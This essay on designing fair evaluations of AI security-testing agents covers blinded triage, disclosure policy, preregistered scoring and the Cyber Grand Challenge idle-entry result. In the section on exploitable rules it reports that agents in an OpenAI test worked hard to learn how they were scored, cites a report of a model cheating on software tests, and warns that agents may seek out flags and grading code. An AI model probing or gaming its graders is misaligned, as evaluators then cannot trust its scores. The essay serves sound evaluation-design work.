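Even detailed rules leave decisions to the people who judge the reports. Blinded triage hides each report's author from these judges while they decide whether the report is valid, whether it is a duplicate, and how severe it is. A colleague who is not judging can prepare the reports as for blinded severity ratings. Moutesidis also mixed in the 34 findings that the agents' own checks had rejected, so that the judge could not tell them from the other 527.

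A blinded judge still needs all the evidence. In the pilot, Moutesidis first gave the judge only a summary of each finding. Findings whose proof was stored elsewhere looked false, so the full version of the agent ranked last. When the judge had all the evidence, that version ranked first.

The company can catch such errors by adding a few reports it already knows to be valid or invalid and checking the verdicts on those first. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of AI systems in a game and a conveyor simulator, tested every analysis script on known positive and negative cases before applying it to the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows why such checks are needed. It found that a bug in its answer-matching code had created a false gap of 48 percentage points.

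Evaluators should triage findings before anyone removes sensitive details. In one of Moutesidis's runs, the agent had taken over an account, but the checker rejected the finding because the software had masked the part of the evidence that the checker needed.

After triage, the company can ask the engineers to guess which agent wrote each report. If both agents wrote equal numbers, random guessing gives about 50% correct. Engineers who get 80 out of 100 right have recognized the agents' styles, and the company should say so when it publishes the results. A language model used as the judge may also recognize the styles. Moutesidis used Claude models both as agents and as judges, and the human review that the registration specified as an independent check is still pending, so the validity figures are provisional.

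### What to publish and what to withhold

Readers can apply their own scoring rules only if they have the data for each finding. For every report, the company should publish the agent, the run, a code for the application, the verdict on validity, any report it duplicates, each engineer's severity rating, the number of affected hosts and whether the agent exploited the flaw. Lin and colleagues' list of findings made it possible to discover P4's missing eight points, but it omits whether the agent exploited each flaw.

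Some of the data would help attackers. The company should withhold working exploits, the locations of unrepaired flaws, passwords and personal data. It should search the evidence files for such material even if its software is supposed to remove it, because Moutesidis found login data from the test systems in files that should have been clean. A registered date for releasing more detail, such as 90 days after the repair, prevents the company from withholding embarrassing findings indefinitely.

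Evaluators who plan to reuse a test also have to protect its tasks and solutions. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders* (2026) withholds them because future models could learn the answers from training data or look them up. It instead releases anonymized outcome tables and analysis scripts, which are enough to recalculate the paper's numbers.

The evaluator can also publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each withheld file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't been changed. If the text is short or predictable, such as a hostname, the evaluator should add a long random string before calculating the hash. Otherwise an attacker could try likely names until one matched. A hash can't show that the withheld verdicts are right, so an outside reviewer should see at least a sample of them in confidence.

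### Findings that nobody foresaw

One objection is that open-ended tests produce results that no plan covers. Suppose the new agent finds a high-severity flaw in a login service that all 12 applications share. The company's rules count findings within each run, so the agent could earn 5 points on every application, raising its average by 5 points. Counting the flaw once would raise the average by 5/12, or about 0.4 points. With a threshold of 3 points, this decision could determine which agent the company uses.

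The company can still decide fairly by asking someone who has seen neither the agent nor the scores to choose a rule. It describes the problem to that person without naming the agent or giving the scores. The company then records the date of the new rule, applies it to both agents, and publishes the results under both the old and new rules. If the two results disagree, readers know that the conclusion depends on the rule change.

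*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) shows a good way to record such changes. In a pilot, none of 36 agents read a message that the experiment depended on, because the notice about it arrived after they had decided to submit their work. The researchers changed the timing and listed in a table what they had registered, what they did instead and why. They posted the code with its hash before the main run.

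### Tests that become too easy

A registered test can also be out of date by the time the evaluator runs it. Every version of the agent had almost perfect precision on the second application in Moutesidis's larger study, so that application could not show how the versions differed. METR has a similar difficulty with long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

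The solution is to register a replacement test in advance. Vaccaro gives the example of switching to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. The company could similarly reserve six harder applications and use them if both agents find more than 90% of the known flaws in the first three. The trigger should depend on the agents' combined performance, because if it depended on which agent was ahead, the company could keep changing the test until its favorite won.

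### Rules that agents and their developers can exploit

Developers can adapt to published rules, as teams in the AI Cyber Challenge did with its scoring guide. This does little harm if the rules match the purpose of the evaluation. If an invalid report really wastes half an hour of the company's time, an agent that leaves out its most doubtful findings to avoid the penalty is doing what the company wants.

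Keeping the rules vague can also cause problems. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) describes finding two contradictory scoring formulas in the broadcast of an earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, and having trouble finding the correct one in print. fuzyll suggests that uncertainty about the rules may have led teams to neglect parts of the contest that were worth points.

The evaluator should publish the scoring rules but protect the flags, the list of known flaws and the grading code, preferably by keeping them on a separate machine that the agents can't reach. Agents may look for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents in an OpenAI test had worked hard to learn how they were scored. All entrants, human or AI, should get the same description of what earns points.

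### The entry that did nothing

The most serious objection is that a rule fixed in advance may be a bad one. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, for example, seven automated systems defended identical sets of programs and attacked one another's copies. In each round, a team's score for each program was 100 × availability × security × evaluation. Availability ranged from 0 to 1. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if one did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose to as much as 2 if the team's attacks on rivals' copies worked.

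A team that did nothing would thus earn 200 points for a program that nobody broke into and 100 for one that was broken into. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, which lost the team up to 200 points. If the team had no attack of its own, the patch then added 100 points for each later round in which it stopped a break-in. It therefore raised the team's total score only if it stopped break-ins for more than two rounds, and successful attacks turned out to be rare.

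The Shellphish team finished third with 254,452 points and won $750,000. In its own account, Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the team calculates that an entry that did nothing would have scored 255,678 and taken third place, ahead of five of the seven finalists. Using the data DARPA released for each round, fuzyll independently calculated a score of 258,500, which would also have placed third. The figures differ, probably because Shellphish assumed that a program stayed broken after the first successful attack, while fuzyll counted only the rounds in which an attack succeeded.

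Both figures may be too high. Rivals may have held back some attacks that would have worked on an unpatched system, or launched them only after every other team had patched. Shellphish doubts that many teams withheld attacks, because the winner had patched only ten programs. But the do-nothing entry would have beaten Shellphish by only 1,226 points, so a few more successful attacks against it could have dropped it below third place.

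fuzyll defends the design and attributes the result to the difficulty of the task. That is partly fair, since an owner whose program nobody can break into is often right to leave it alone. But a score that is mostly available for doing nothing is poor evidence of skill. The winner's 270,042 points were only 5.6% more than Shellphish's estimate for the idle entry.

Organizers can find such problems by scoring invented entrants before registering a rule. Under the company's rules, an agent that reports nothing gets 0 points. One that copies a scanner's output, with six unexploited low-severity flaws and 40 invalid reports, gets 6 × 1 − 40 × 0.5 = −14. One that exploits a single critical flaw and stops gets 8. This ranking makes sense, but if the company objects to five exploited low-severity flaws outscoring a critical one, it should change the weights before registering the rule.

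Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, set the scoring rules in advance for a planned intrusion detection contest, using simulated attacks and defenses to check that the rules rewarded a balance of accuracy, speed and cost. Trial rounds also help. In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch counted only if the same team had also proved the vulnerability, which disadvantaged teams that were better at repair. Zhang and colleagues report that the organizers dropped this requirement for the final and held three unscored rounds before it.

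Preregistration can show that nobody chose the rule to suit the results, but not that the rule fits the question, so a sensitivity analysis is still necessary. Vaccaro suggests also registering the alternatives it will test, so that nobody can choose those afterward either. ForAllSecure was the clear winner of the Cyber Grand Challenge under the official rule. But when teams are ranked by flags captured, Shellphish comes first with 402 and ForAllSecure drops to sixth with 187, partly because ForAllSecure's system stopped working about halfway through.

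The second ranking can't show who would have won if only flags had counted, because the teams might all have played differently. Shellphish chose when to attack and patch with the official formula in mind, and the other teams probably did too. Rescoring doesn't have this limitation when the entrants never knew the rule.
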